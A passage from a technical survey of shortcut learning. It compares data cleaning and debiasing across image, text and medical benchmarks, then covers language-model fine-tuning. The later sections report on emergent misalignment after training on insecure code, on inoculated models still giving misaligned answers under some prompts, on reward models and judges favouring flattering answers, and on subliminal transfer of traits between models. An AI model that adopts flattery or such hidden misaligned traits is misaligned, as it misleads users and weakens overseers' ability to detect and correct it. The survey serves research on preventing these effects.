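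The second test used small photos of cats and dogs with four artificial cues, such as a coloured border. Each cue was easier to learn than the animals. ERM scored 99.2% on ordinary test images and 0% on the worst group. Covering all four cues raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%, but covering three raised it to only 6.3% on average. When covering a cue significantly changed a group's accuracy, the change was in the predicted direction 97.6% of the time.

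One prediction was that covering another cue would not affect groups whose misleading cues were already covered, but these groups lost 8.5 points on average. The core feature was unreliable for some animals, and the network had been using the remaining cues to help classify them.

Training the network to ignore some cues did not teach it to ignore others. Debiasing against four of eight cues lowered accuracy from 89.7% to 47.3% on groups where the only misleading cues were among the other four.

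Bad edits lowered accuracy most when only some of the cues were covered. On the bird images with only the background covered, 5% bad edits lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%, which is below ERM. With both cues covered, the same share lowered it from 98.2% to 96.8%. Alavi's predicted tolerances of 10% and 50% were far too high. Correcting for the 21% share of waterbirds reduces them to 3% and 21%, close to where accuracy broke down, but Alavi derived this correction after seeing the failure. On the cat and dog images, accuracy fell gradually, without a clear threshold.

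### PEEL and the quality of its edits

Alavi turns the theory into a procedure called PEEL (Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn):

1. Propose types of edit, such as replacing the background.
2. Apply them to held-out images and discard the edits that the validator rejects.
3. Keep the types that change the model's score more than harmless edits do, such as flipping the image.
4. Audit 50 accepted edits of each remaining type, and drop the type if its share of bad edits could plausibly exceed 15%.
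5. Retrain the model on edited images, and repeat until no new type passes.

On the bird data with two cues, PEEL found both and reached 98.2% worst-group accuracy. Without the audit, PEEL kept edits that swapped the bird itself, and worst-group accuracy was 85.6%.

A variant, MD-PEEL, looks for cues by comparing images the model gets wrong or classifies with low confidence to those it classifies most confidently. Language models then turn the differences into suggested edits. Alavi tried it with exact edits from the benchmarks' own tools and with edits from an image generator. The table gives worst-group accuracy. DFR uses group labels, while ShortcutProbe, an earlier method, needs only ordinary labels on held-out data.

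| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% |
| MD-PEEL, exact edits | 93.5% | 94.1% | Not available |
| MD-PEEL, generated edits | 80.0% | 72.0% | 42.8% |
| ShortcutProbe | 85.6% | 88.5% | 82.4% |
| DFR | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% |

The exact edits show how well the method works when the right tools already exist. Generated edits are closer to what a developer would have, and with them the method did worse than ShortcutProbe on all three datasets. Generated edits worked better on Spawrious, a dog-breed dataset in which the location is the cue. Worst-group accuracy rose from 55.1% to 73.2% on one version and from 34.1% to 46.5% on another, while ShortcutProbe gave no improvement on either.

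The generated edits rarely damaged the object, but many did not change the cue. On the bird and car images, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background. On CelebA, the edit that changed gender directly failed the audit. One run then trained on edits involving beards and a sports stadium, and the other two had no usable edits.

On text, MD-PEEL's search never proposed word overlap, the cue that HANS tests. A language model rewrote MultiNLI pairs according to 12 instructions, such as adding a negation or changing the style. Training BERT on all 12 kinds of rewrite raised its HANS accuracy from 59.0% to 64.7%, while MD-PEEL reached 62.8%. Product-of-experts training with a model of word overlap, built by hand in advance, reached 69.8%.

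### Where the linear model falls short

The theory treats each cue as a separate amount to add or subtract, so it does not cover cues that work only in combination, such as the pairings of question words and pictured objects in the VQA data. It also assumes that every training example is edited and that the edit removes the cue completely. In simulations that edited only half the examples, the model still relied partly on the covered cues, and only 35% of the predicted declines occurred. For the bird images, the networks' average saliences implied that they would classify every group correctly at every level of coverage. The declines came from individual birds that were hard to classify, so the theory predicted the direction of the declines but not their size.

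Removing a cue can also remove part of the core feature. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that correct CLIP's output features without changing the model itself. One of them, PRISM, uses a language model to predict the cues from the class names, then removes the matching directions from the features. On UrbanCars, a classifier trained on the corrected features scored 3.23% on the worst group, compared with 38.71% for uncorrected features. The language model could predict that trucks appear on country roads, but the class names gave no indication of the objects pasted beside the cars.

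Naming both cues correctly raised the score to only 17.74%. In Alavi's model, covering both cues cannot hurt the worst group's performance. But in CLIP's features, the directions for the two cues overlap, and Mertia and colleagues suggest that removing those directions also removes information about the cars.

Their own method works without naming any cues. It finds pairs of images from different classes that CLIP places unusually close together, then learns to move them apart. On UrbanCars, 94.8% of these pairs shared a background type or an object type, compared with 18.1% of all pairs from different classes. Worst-group accuracy reached 81.18%. The method may work less well where classes really look alike, since the closest pairs could then be similar for legitimate reasons.

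### What annotators should do first

According to the theory, annotators should start with the strongest cue, which may not be the easiest to edit. They can estimate a cue's strength by changing it in a sample of examples and measuring how far the model's score moves. Counting changed answers is less reliable, because other cues can keep the answer the same even when the score moves. With eight cues in the cat and dog images, a test based on changed answers found no cues in three of five runs, while one based on scores found all eight in every run.

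Annotators should repeat the search after each round of cleaning. In one run on the bird images, MD-PEEL found the watermark only after covering the background. Annotators should also report accuracy for every group, since worst-group accuracy can rise while accuracy on another group falls.

Someone also has to check that the edits changed the cue and left the core feature alone. Automatic validators can miss serious damage, as in one of Alavi's experiments, where CLIP accepted 92% of the edits that had altered the bird. If a checker finds no bad edits in a random sample of $n$, the true share of bad edits is below roughly $3/n$ with 95% confidence. A clean sample of 50 therefore rules out rates above about 6%. The tolerance for the bird images with only the background covered was about 3%, which would take a clean sample of about 100 to confirm. All of Alavi's audits were automatic, so the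 error rate of human checkers is still unknown.

Edits that target specific cues require a list of those cues, unlike counterfactual rewriting by people. The list will always be incomplete, and the missing cues cannot be identified from labelled examples alone.

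## Direct comparisons of cleaning and debiasing

Once a cue is identified, a developer can either remove it from the data or train the model to ignore it. Several studies have tried both on the same task. A fair comparison would use the same network, the same amount of tuning and the same knowledge of the cue for both remedies, but most of these studies don't match at least one of these conditions.

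### Filtering generated text

Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, replaced the training data for NLI and compared the result with debiasing losses. They started from a list of features that should not reveal the label: single words, pairs of neighbouring words, the length of the hypothesis, its length relative to the premise, word overlap, and the prediction of a hypothesis-only model. Their algorithm, z-filtering, then builds a new dataset in batches:

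1. Compute the $z$-statistic of every feature for every label in the dataset built so far.
2. For each label, list the $k$ features with the highest $z$.
3. Take the next batch of candidate pairs. Reject a pair if it has any feature on the list for its own label, and add the others to the dataset.
4. Repeat until no candidates remain.

Suppose the growing dataset has 200 pairs with "nobody", of which 110 are contradictions. With an expected share of 1/3, $z$ is 6.5. If this puts the word on the list for contradiction, the filter rejects further contradictions with "nobody" but still accepts entailed and neutral pairs. After it accepts 60 of those, $z$ falls to 3.1, and the word may drop off the list.

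SNLI has only 13 pairs with "nobody" that are not contradictions, too few to supply those 60, so Wu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a text-generating model, to write new ones. After training on SNLI, the generator also reproduced the artifacts, and z-filtering rejected about 85% of the pairs it wrote. Wu and colleagues then trained it further to make the rejected pairs less likely, penalizing only the words responsible when they could identify them. Finally, they used a RoBERTa model trained on the original data to remove generated pairs whose labels looked doubtful.

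They combined original and generated pairs in several ways. The augmented dataset keeps all the original pairs and adds generated ones that pass the filter. For one of the filtered datasets, they applied z-filtering to the original pairs first and then to the generated ones. For the comparison, they trained BERT on the new data with the ordinary loss, on the original data with product-of-experts training, and on new data with product-of-experts training. The hard pairs in the table are test pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong.

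| Training | Hard SNLI pairs | Hard MultiNLI pairs | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data, ordinary loss | 80.3% | 75.9% | 54.4% |
| Original data, product of experts | 82.9% | 77.5% | 63.4% |
| Augmented data, ordinary loss | 81.8% | 78.6% | 62.6% |
| Filtered data, ordinary loss | 82.8% | 79.2% | 67.7% |
| New data, product of experts | 84.5% | 80.0% | 68.8% |

The new data in the last row are the filtered set for SNLI and the augmented set for the other two tests. Filtering and product of experts were about equal on SNLI, and filtering did better on the other tests. But published HANS scores for other debiasing losses were 69% to 71%, so the result on HANS depends on which loss is used for comparison. Filtering also lowered accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs from 90.5% to 88.1%, while product of experts barely changed it.

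Neither remedy needed new human labels, but both required someone to have already identified the cues. The filter's list included hypothesis wording and word overlap, the two cues these tests target. The new datasets were also nearly twice as large as the originals, and a larger model than BERT had screened them, so removing cues may not explain the whole gain. With RoBERTa-large, the augmented data raised accuracy by 2.9 points on HANS but only 0.25 points on the hard MultiNLI pairs.

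### Balancing the groups

If every example has a group label, the simplest way to clean the data is to discard examples at random until every group is as small as the smallest. This leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds and 5,548 of the 162,770 in CelebA. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared it with group DRO and JTT. They also tried drawing every group, or every class, equally often during training. Each method had the same pretrained network for a given dataset and 50 random combinations of settings, and they chose among these by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. Worst-group test accuracy was:

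| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 85.5% | 79.7% | 61.3% | 67.6% |
| JTT | No | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.8% | 67.5% |
| Classes drawn equally | No | 86.1% | 82.9% | 67.5% | 68.0% |
| Groups drawn equally | Yes | 87.6% | 84.3% | 72.0% | 69.6% |
| Groups cut to equal size | Yes | 89.1% | 85.6% | 71.8% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1% | 86.9% | 69.9% | 78.0% |

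Among the methods that train with group labels, the differences were statistically significant only on MultiNLI. Training on groups cut to equal size took 5 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 39 minutes for group DRO.

In MultiNLI, the cue is a negation word in the hypothesis, and only 7% of the training pairs have one. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic for such a mild cue. Cutting the groups to equal size discards more than 95% of the pairs, including many that would have helped the model learn inference. Group DRO keeps all the data and can adjust the group weights during training.

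JTT beat ERM by only 0.6 points on average, partly because Idrissi and colleagues tuned ERM well. Their ERM reached 85.5% on Waterbirds, far above the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues had reported. When Idrissi and colleagues instead chose models by average accuracy, as a developer without group labels would have to, every method lost between 10 and 24 points. Training on equal-sized groups lost the least (10.4 points), while group DRO lost 14.9 and JTT lost 19.7.

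### Training on a selected tenth of the data

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* selects a small training set without group labels. It begins by training two networks. The first, like the biased network in LfF, gives extra weight to the examples that are already easiest for it. The second trains with the first network's log-probabilities added to its own scores, much as in product-of-experts training.

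Each example then gets two scores, its average loss over training in each network. A high loss in the biased network suggests that the example's cue is misleading, so the algorithm selects examples with high losses first. It fills the remaining places using the loss in the other network, which estimates how hard the core feature is. It takes the easiest remaining examples if the selection is large, and examples with a range of difficulties if it is small. Finally, an ordinary model trains on the selection.

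The Waterbirds training set has 240 images with a mismatched background. A tenth of the set is about 480 images, so a perfect selection would include all 240 and be half mismatched. Training on the selected tenth gave a worst-group accuracy of 91.9%, compared with 81.2% for ordinary training on the full set and 62.2% for training on a random tenth. Overall accuracy was 92.8%, down from 98.0% with training on the full set.

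The claim that selection beats debiasing is better supported on some datasets than others. For Waterbirds, the paper copied most of the rival methods' results from earlier work, including 91.4% for group DRO and 92.1% for last-layer retraining (DFR), so differences of a point or less mean little. It ran the rival methods itself on two other image datasets. Selection reached 79.4% on MetaShift and 84.3% on a version of UrbanCars, compared with 74.1% and 71.3% for group DRO. Using group labels to select a balanced tenth of the data gave 84.0% on UrbanCars, so the selection scores were about as useful as the labels on that dataset.

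Other selection rules can lower worst-group accuracy. Keeping the examples on which a network makes the largest errors early in training, a common rule, gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.1% on Waterbirds but 35.2% on MetaShift, where keeping a random tenth of the data gave 66.0%. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) tested five scores and five selection policies on ten datasets and found large differences in worst-group accuracy even when average accuracy was similar. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, also report state-of-the-art results from removing examples when the cue is identifiable. They found that a small number of examples with a simple cue and a complex core feature can be enough to make a model rely on the cue.

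### Artifacts in skin-lesion images

In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) hand-labelled seven artifacts that models could use as cues in photos of skin lesions: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink markings and patches. They labelled 2,594 training images and 872 images from a teaching atlas. Each artifact was only modestly correlated with malignancy. To show whether models relied on the artifacts, the researchers built a "trap" split, in which the artifacts predict one diagnosis in the training images and the opposite one in the test images.

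The cleaning method replaced everything outside the lesion with the average training image, which requires an outline of each lesion but no artifact labels. The debiasing method, Learning Not to Learn, attaches one small classifier per artifact to the network's internal features and reverses the gradient that flows back from each classifier. The classifiers are trained to detect the artifacts, while the reversed gradients change the features to make detection harder.

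With the same small network, cleaning raised AUC on the trap test by 0.18 and debiasing raised it by 0.07. On the atlas images, which come from a different source, cleaning lowered AUC by 0.02 and debiasing raised it by 0.04. The researchers concluded that debiasing methods were not ready for use on skin lesions. Cleaning also had limits, because hair, bubbles and rulers often lie on top of the lesion, and the surrounding skin may contain legitimate evidence.

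Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2022), in *Skin Deep Unlearning*, objected that the seven artifact classifiers might have interfered with one another. They debiased against one artifact at a time and tested on 130 lesions, each with and without the artifact. Learning Not to Learn raised AUC from 0.90 to 0.96 on images with ink markings, and a related method raised it from 0.83 to 0.96 on images with rulers. AUC on the clean versions stayed at about 0.99. They did not test a cleaning method, but they noted that cropping out ink markings safely takes an experienced dermatologist, whereas untrained people can often label artifacts quickly.

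Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2022) followed up with *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models*, in which they trained models with group DRO. They treated each combination of artifacts and diagnosis as a group, which gave more than 90 non-empty groups. Hand-labelling their 12,360 training images would have been slow, so they predicted the artifacts with classifiers trained on the earlier labels. They also cleaned the test images by replacing the background with random noise and enlarging the lesion to fill the frame.

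On the most biased version of the trap test, group DRO raised AUC from 0.58 to 0.68. Cleaning the test images raised the ordinary model's AUC to more than 0.72 without retraining, and combining the two methods raised it to 0.74. The ordinary model had therefore learned useful features of the lesions, but the artifacts overrode them.

The gains were much less consistent on images from other sources. Group DRO helped on one collection at every level of training bias, but on the atlas's ordinary photos it helped only when the bias was high. It did not help on the atlas's dermoscopic images, which are taken through a skin microscope. The full combination helped on a fourth collection and did worse than the alternatives on the rest. The two collections with the largest gains had artifacts that were also in the training data, dark corners in one and ink markings in the other. The researchers infer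 that the models had learned to ignore the listed artifacts rather than to rely on medically meaningful features.

### A benchmark on medical scans

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, kept more conditions fixed. They gave every method the same type of network for a given dataset and the cue's value for every training image. They chose models by validation loss. The cue was the patient's sex in a task to detect fluid around the lungs in CheXpert X-rays, an artificial noise pattern in a task to detect drusen (deposits under the retina) in eye scans, and line thickness in a task using handwritten digits. The cue matched the label in 95% of training images and was misleading in 95% of the images in the hardest test.

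For cleaning, they repeated the rare combinations of cue and label until all combinations were equally common. Most of the debiasing methods split the network's internal representation $z$ into a part for the disease, $z_1$, and a part for the cue, $z_2$, and added a penalty for statistical dependence between the two:

$$\text{loss} = L_{\text{classification}} + \lambda\, D(z_1, z_2)$$

They tried three choices of $D$, and the choice mattered a lot. On the hardest X-ray test, AUC was 0.46 with ordinary training and 0.49 with distance correlation, which compares the distances between examples in the two parts. It rose to 0.85 with MINE, which uses an extra network to estimate the mutual information between the parts. Repeating the rare combinations gave an AUC of 0.84 and took 2 minutes to train, compared with 52 minutes for MINE.

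On the eye scans, rebalancing gave an AUC of 0.90 and distance correlation gave 0.88, while combining them gave 0.98. On the X-rays, the combination was no better than rebalancing alone, within the margin of error, but it removed more of the cue from the model. After ordinary training, a simple classifier could recover the patient's sex from the disease part with 85% accuracy. This fell to 67% after rebalancing and 54% after both remedies, compared with 50% for guessing.

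### Why the results disagree

The table gives one or two results from each study that compared the remedies. The figures are accuracy on HANS, worst-group accuracy on the next three tests, and AUC on the medical ones, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Study and test | Annotation needed | Ordinary training | Cleaning | Debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, HANS | A list of suspected cues | 54.4% | 67.7% | 63.4% |
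| Idrissi and colleagues, Waterbirds | Group labels | 85.5% | 89.1% | 87.1% |
| Idrissi and colleagues, MultiNLI | Group labels | 67.6% | 68.9% | 78.0% |
| *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, UrbanCars | Cleaning: none. Debiasing: group labels for validation | 66.0% | 84.3% | 78.7% |
| Bissoto and colleagues (2020), trap test | Cleaning: lesion outlines. Debiasing: artifact labels | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
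| Bissoto and colleagues (2020), atlas | As above | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Bissoto and colleagues (2022), trap test | Cleaning: lesion outlines. Debiasing: artifact labels, mostly predicted | 0.58 | Over 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Müller and Berens, X-rays | Patient's sex | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Müller and Berens, eye scans | Noise pattern | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Cleaning outperforms debiasing in more rows of the table, but this is weak evidence that it is better in general. In most of the studies, somebody had already identified the cue, which is the hardest part of cleaning. When the cue is unknown, the choice is between methods such as JTT and memorization-guided selection, which both use how a network learns to guess which examples to target.

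The choice of test can reverse the ranking of methods even for the same trained models, as with the skin lesions. A trap test changes only the listed artifacts, so removing the whole background looks very effective. Images from another clinic differ in many other ways, and removing the surrounding skin may leave the model with less useful information.

The number of counterexamples in the training data also matters. Repeating the rare combinations worked for Müller and Berens because the cue was misleading in 5% of their training images. Without any such images, repetition would have had no effect, as Roder and Schweighofer found on Waterbirds, and only new examples, such as the pairs Wu and colleagues generated, could have helped. When counterexamples are plentiful, there may be little left to fix. On the digits, no method improved much on ordinary training until the cue matched the label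 in more than 85% of the images.

The result also depends on the method chosen for each remedy. If Müller and Berens had tested only distance correlation on the X-rays, debiasing would have looked almost useless.

### Methods that belong to both camps

Reweighting is hard to classify as either a change to the data or a change to training. Idrissi and colleagues and Müller and Berens treat oversampling rare groups as a change to the data. But on average, oversampling has the same effect as multiplying those groups' losses by a weight. Serrano and colleagues weighted losses this way for single words, and group DRO does so with weights that change during training.

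In practice, equal sampling behaves more like group DRO than like discarding examples. When Idrissi and colleagues considered only models with weak regularization and no early stopping, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12.0 points for sampling groups equally and 10.3 for group DRO, but only 1.5 for discarding examples to make groups equal in size. This fits Puli and colleagues' point that discarding examples can change the max-margin solution, while reweighting them cannot.

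Early stopping makes even this distinction less clear. During one pass through CelebA with equal sampling, the model trains on each of the 1,387 blond men about 29 times, but on only about 43% of the 71,629 women who are not blond. The rest of these women have no more effect on that pass than if they had been discarded.

Memorization-guided selection uses a debiasing network to clean the data. The network selects a smaller set of examples, and the final model trains on them in the ordinary way. If the network wrongly treats the core feature as the shortcut cue, the error affects which examples are selected, and so affects any model later trained on them.

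## Shortcuts in language-model fine-tuning and agent training

Nobody can read all of a large language model's pretraining data, so developers cannot list the cues in it, let alone remove them. They have more control over later stages of training, such as fine-tuning on a smaller set of examples, training on people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its actions. Each of these stages can also add new cues.

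### Whether scale has removed the problem

A huge and varied dataset should contain counterexamples to most misleading cues. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on such data is enough to keep models that answer questions about images from relying on these cues. They had no list of cues, so they looked for them in the mistakes of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which got 11,225 of 55,911 benchmark questions wrong. When asked, GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these errors to a misleading cue, and human annotators agreed in 194 cases. In one case, an umbrella suggested rain although the picture showed sunshine.

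For each of these cases, an image generator made ten pictures with the cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. The team kept the 124 cues for which at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate on the pictures with the cue.

GPT-4o scored 42.9% on the generated pictures with a misleading cue and 80.5% on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks. Guessing would give 40.7%. The newest models in the study, o3 and o4-mini, scored 50.0% and 51.5% with the cue, and 85.5% and 82.0% on ordinary questions. The gap exaggerates how often cues mislead these models, because the team selected cues that had already misled GPT-4o. The ordinary questions also use different pictures rather than the same ones without the cue. Still, scale had not solved the problem by mid-2025, though models from late 2026 may do much better.

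Asking GPT-4o to look for misleading features before answering raised its score when the cue was present to 58.1%. Fine-tuning had a larger effect. The team fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama-3.2-11B, on generated pictures for some of the cues and tested it on photos with other cues. Its accuracy on those photos rose from 41.6% to 80.0%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 73.4% to 56.8%.

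Yang, Lee and colleagues suggest that models rely on shortcuts for some of their ordinary performance. The model may also have learned a new shortcut, avoiding the obvious answer, because the cue suggested a wrong answer in every training picture. Mixing ordinary questions into the training data reduced the damage, and the model scored 71.2% on the unfamiliar cues and 64.7% on ordinary questions.

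### Cues in preference data

Chatbots learn much of their style from people's comparisons. A rater reads two answers to a question and picks the better one. A reward model then learns to give each answer $R$ to a question $Q$ a score $W$ that predicts these choices:

$$P(R_1 \text{ beats } R_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(W(Q,R_1)-W(Q,R_2))}}$$

The data records which answer the rater chose but not why, so the reward model can learn to give high scores to answers with any feature that often accompanies the chosen answer. Further training then pushes the chatbot towards answers with high scores.

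In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a widely used collection. When only one of the two answers contained a list, raters chose that answer 65.5% of the time. A reward model that used no other information about the answers could match this rate by adding $\ln(0.655/0.345) \approx 0.64$ to the score of any answer with a list. Some lists probably made an answer clearer, but the bonus would also go to lists that added nothing.

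To isolate such features, the researchers had a language model rewrite answers to add length, a list, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. It then rewrote each answer again without the feature, so that both versions had been rewritten. People judged 100 pairs for each feature, with three raters per pair.

On average, four reward models trained on the collection disagreed with the majority of raters in 39.4% of pairs. Disagreement was highest for jargon and vagueness, at more than 50%, and lowest for lists, which people liked about as much as the reward models did. Commercial language models, which developers also use as judges, chose the more flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

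As a remedy, Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as vagueness or jargon, and added it to the answer that raters had rejected. They kept the original labels and fine-tuned the reward models on these counterfactual pairs together with ordinary ones. Disagreement with raters fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user. Scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

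The researchers attribute these increases to overcorrection, since the reward models had not favoured lists or flattery more than people did. The design makes overcorrection likely because the feature appears only in the rejected answer of every edited pair, so a reward model can reduce its loss by penalizing the feature itself. Gardner and colleagues' calculation for edited reviews shows the same risk when edits always point in one direction.

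The method also needs a starting list of features, which automatic search may not supply. UNMASK, for example, found no usable patterns in one part of another preference collection.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting changes the instructions in the training data but not the answers. The training prompts ask for the unwanted behaviour, and the developer removes that request when the model is deployed. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) developed the idea at the same time, in papers that share the main title *Inoculation Prompting*.

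Wichers and colleagues tested it on a planted cue by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance were always rated 3 or 4, and all others were rated 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this link, so a model that relied on it would score badly.

The inoculation prompts used in training stated that reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment than others. The best wording recovered most of the accuracy lost to the cue. Prompts that named the wrong concept, such as food or shoe size, worked much worse, so the benefit does not come simply from using different prompts in training and testing.

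Wichers and colleagues sketch an explanation. Let $T_{\text{before}}$ and $T_{\text{after}}$ be how strongly the model shows the unwanted behaviour without the special prompt, before and after fine-tuning. Let $T_{\text{data}}$ be its strength in the training data, and $T_{\text{prompted}}$ its strength when the original model receives the inoculation prompt. Then

$$T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}} = k\,(T_{\text{data}} - T_{\text{prompted}})$$

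where $k$ measures how well the effect of training carries over to ordinary prompts. Suppose that $k = 1$, the training data show the behaviour at a strength of 90, and the original model shows it at 10. Ordinary fine-tuning raises it to 90. If an inoculation prompt alone brings the original model to 80, fine-tuning with that prompt adds only 10, and the final strength is 20.

The prompt has much the same role as the bias-only model in product-of-experts training. Once the prompt accounts for the behaviour, training on the examples changes the model little. The formula also implies that a prompt should work better if it strongly elicits the behaviour before fine-tuning. Across prompts, the correlation between how strongly a prompt elicited the behaviour and how well it worked was 0.90 in the restaurant experiment and between 0.57 and 0.69 in three others.

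Tan and colleagues found similar evidence. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions with answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts said that the model always speaks Spanish, it answered new questions in English after training, often in capitals. In another experiment, a prompt whose meaning depended on an invented fact worked only after the model had learned that fact.

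Inoculation has also been used against emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. A prompt describing the model as malicious greatly reduced this effect in three datasets.

### Where inoculation fails

Wichers and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to know the unwanted behaviour before training in order to describe it. The wording can also matter a great deal. When they tried to stop a model from agreeing with users' wrong answers to maths problems, the training prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective.

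An inoculated model can still show the behaviour when a prompt brings it out. The inoculated restaurant model relied more on ambiance when a test prompt told it to. Less obvious prompts can have the same effect. In one experiment in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), inoculated models gave misaligned answers 2% of the time without special instructions, compared with 11% for models without inoculation. Under some other test prompts, the inoculated models' rate rose to 13%. With a different inoculation prompt, even an instruction to adopt a helpful, honest and harmless character increased misalignment.

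*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a related weakness in a version of inoculation that uses an invented word as the signal. Prompts that negated the inoculation instruction often still brought out the behaviour, though the effect's strength varied widely between training runs.

Inoculation can also suppress behaviour the developer wants. In one experiment by Wichers and colleagues, inoculating against playfulness prevented a model from learning empathy, probably because playful answers already tend to be empathetic.

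In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) tried to fix both problems in six experiments. Each experiment paired a wanted trait with an unwanted one, such as answering in French and writing in capitals. In the main tests, 95% of the training examples showed both traits and 5% showed only the wanted one. Their method uses the inoculation prompt only for examples that show both traits. It gives the other examples a variety of ordinary prompts and repeats those examples until they make up a quarter of the training.

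This reduced the unwanted trait under unrelated prompts more than ordinary inoculation did in all six experiments, and on average it preserved more of the wanted trait. Part of the gain came from repeating examples, but the method still did better than ordinary inoculation with the same repeated examples.

The clean examples serve a similar purpose to the small balanced set in last-layer retraining, and someone has to choose them. Treating mixed examples as clean substantially increased the unwanted trait, while inoculating clean examples by mistake had little effect on it. It is therefore safer for an annotator to leave doubtful examples out of the clean set. Dymkiewicz and colleagues constructed their examples and already knew which were clean, so they did not test how well an annotator or a program would choose clean examples from real data.

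### Blocking a concept during fine-tuning

In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning, which changes the model's internal activity instead of its prompts. A concept often corresponds to a direction in that activity. Researchers identify the directions for an unwanted concept, and the training program removes them at every step, so the model has to learn the task without using that concept.

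*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* compares this with its own label-free method, GRASP, which first fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way. For each weight matrix, it finds the strongest single pattern in the change, described by an output direction $u$ and an input direction $v$. It then discards the fine-tuned weights and trains again, subtracting this pattern from each gradient $g$:

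$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g,\, uv^{\top}\rangle\, uv^{\top}$$

The model keeps what it already knew about the concept but cannot easily learn to rely on it more. The table shows results for a 32-billion-parameter model that learned to write insecure code. Writing insecure code is the intended task here, so a high score in the last column is good.

| Fine-tuning method | Misaligned answers on other subjects | Insecure code on new tasks |
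|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| Concept ablation, directions from principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| Concept ablation, directions from a sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP | 0.0% | 92.3% |

Instead of using labels, GRASP assumes that the unwanted trait pushes the weights in a consistent direction, and more strongly than any single part of the task does. If the task is simple, the strongest pattern could be the task itself, and GRASP would block what the developer wants to teach. The experiments used varied tasks for which these assumptions were plausible.

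One of these tasks used real Reddit posts about personal finance, 70% of which leaned politically right. After ordinary fine-tuning, the probability of a right-leaning answer on other political topics rose from 0.336 to 0.473. With GRASP, it rose only to 0.397.

### Correct labels and hidden signals

Fine-tuning data can include notes about the examples, such as a quality grade or a score from a reward model. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) tested what happens when such a note always predicts the answer. They fine-tuned three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on commonsense multiple-choice questions. Every training label was correct, and each correct option had the note "Reward: 5" beside it, while each wrong option had "Reward: 0".

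When the researchers moved the high score to a wrong option, models trained with notes chose that option 97% to 100% of the time, compared with 12% to 16% for models trained without them. The effect was just as strong when the note used a nonsense word, "Florp", in place of "Reward".

When the test questions had no notes, the models still answered 72% to 78% correctly on average, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the shortcut. The models had learned to answer the questions but did not use this knowledge when a note was present. The damage was easier to see on maths questions, where accuracy without notes was 81% to 87% after training with notes that were right half the time, but 32% to 41% after training with notes that were always right.

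Telling two of the models to ignore the notes did not help; they still followed the misleading note on 97% and 100% of the questions. Making the notes less reliable during training worked much better. On a set of science questions, one model followed misleading notes 94.6% of the time when the training notes had always been right, and 5.3% when they had been right only half the time.

A person reading the data could easily see these notes, but might not suspect them when every label is correct. Jia and Wu recommend checking which fields predict the answer, then moving or removing each one while keeping the question fixed. They also suggest deleting unnecessary fields or weakening their link to the answer, but their own notes were artificial and they have not tested either remedy on real training data.

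Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that one language model can pass a trait to another through apparently unrelated data. This effect, called subliminal learning, is harder to prevent by inspecting data. *Nature* published the study in 2026, according to Hughes's Live Science article, *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*.

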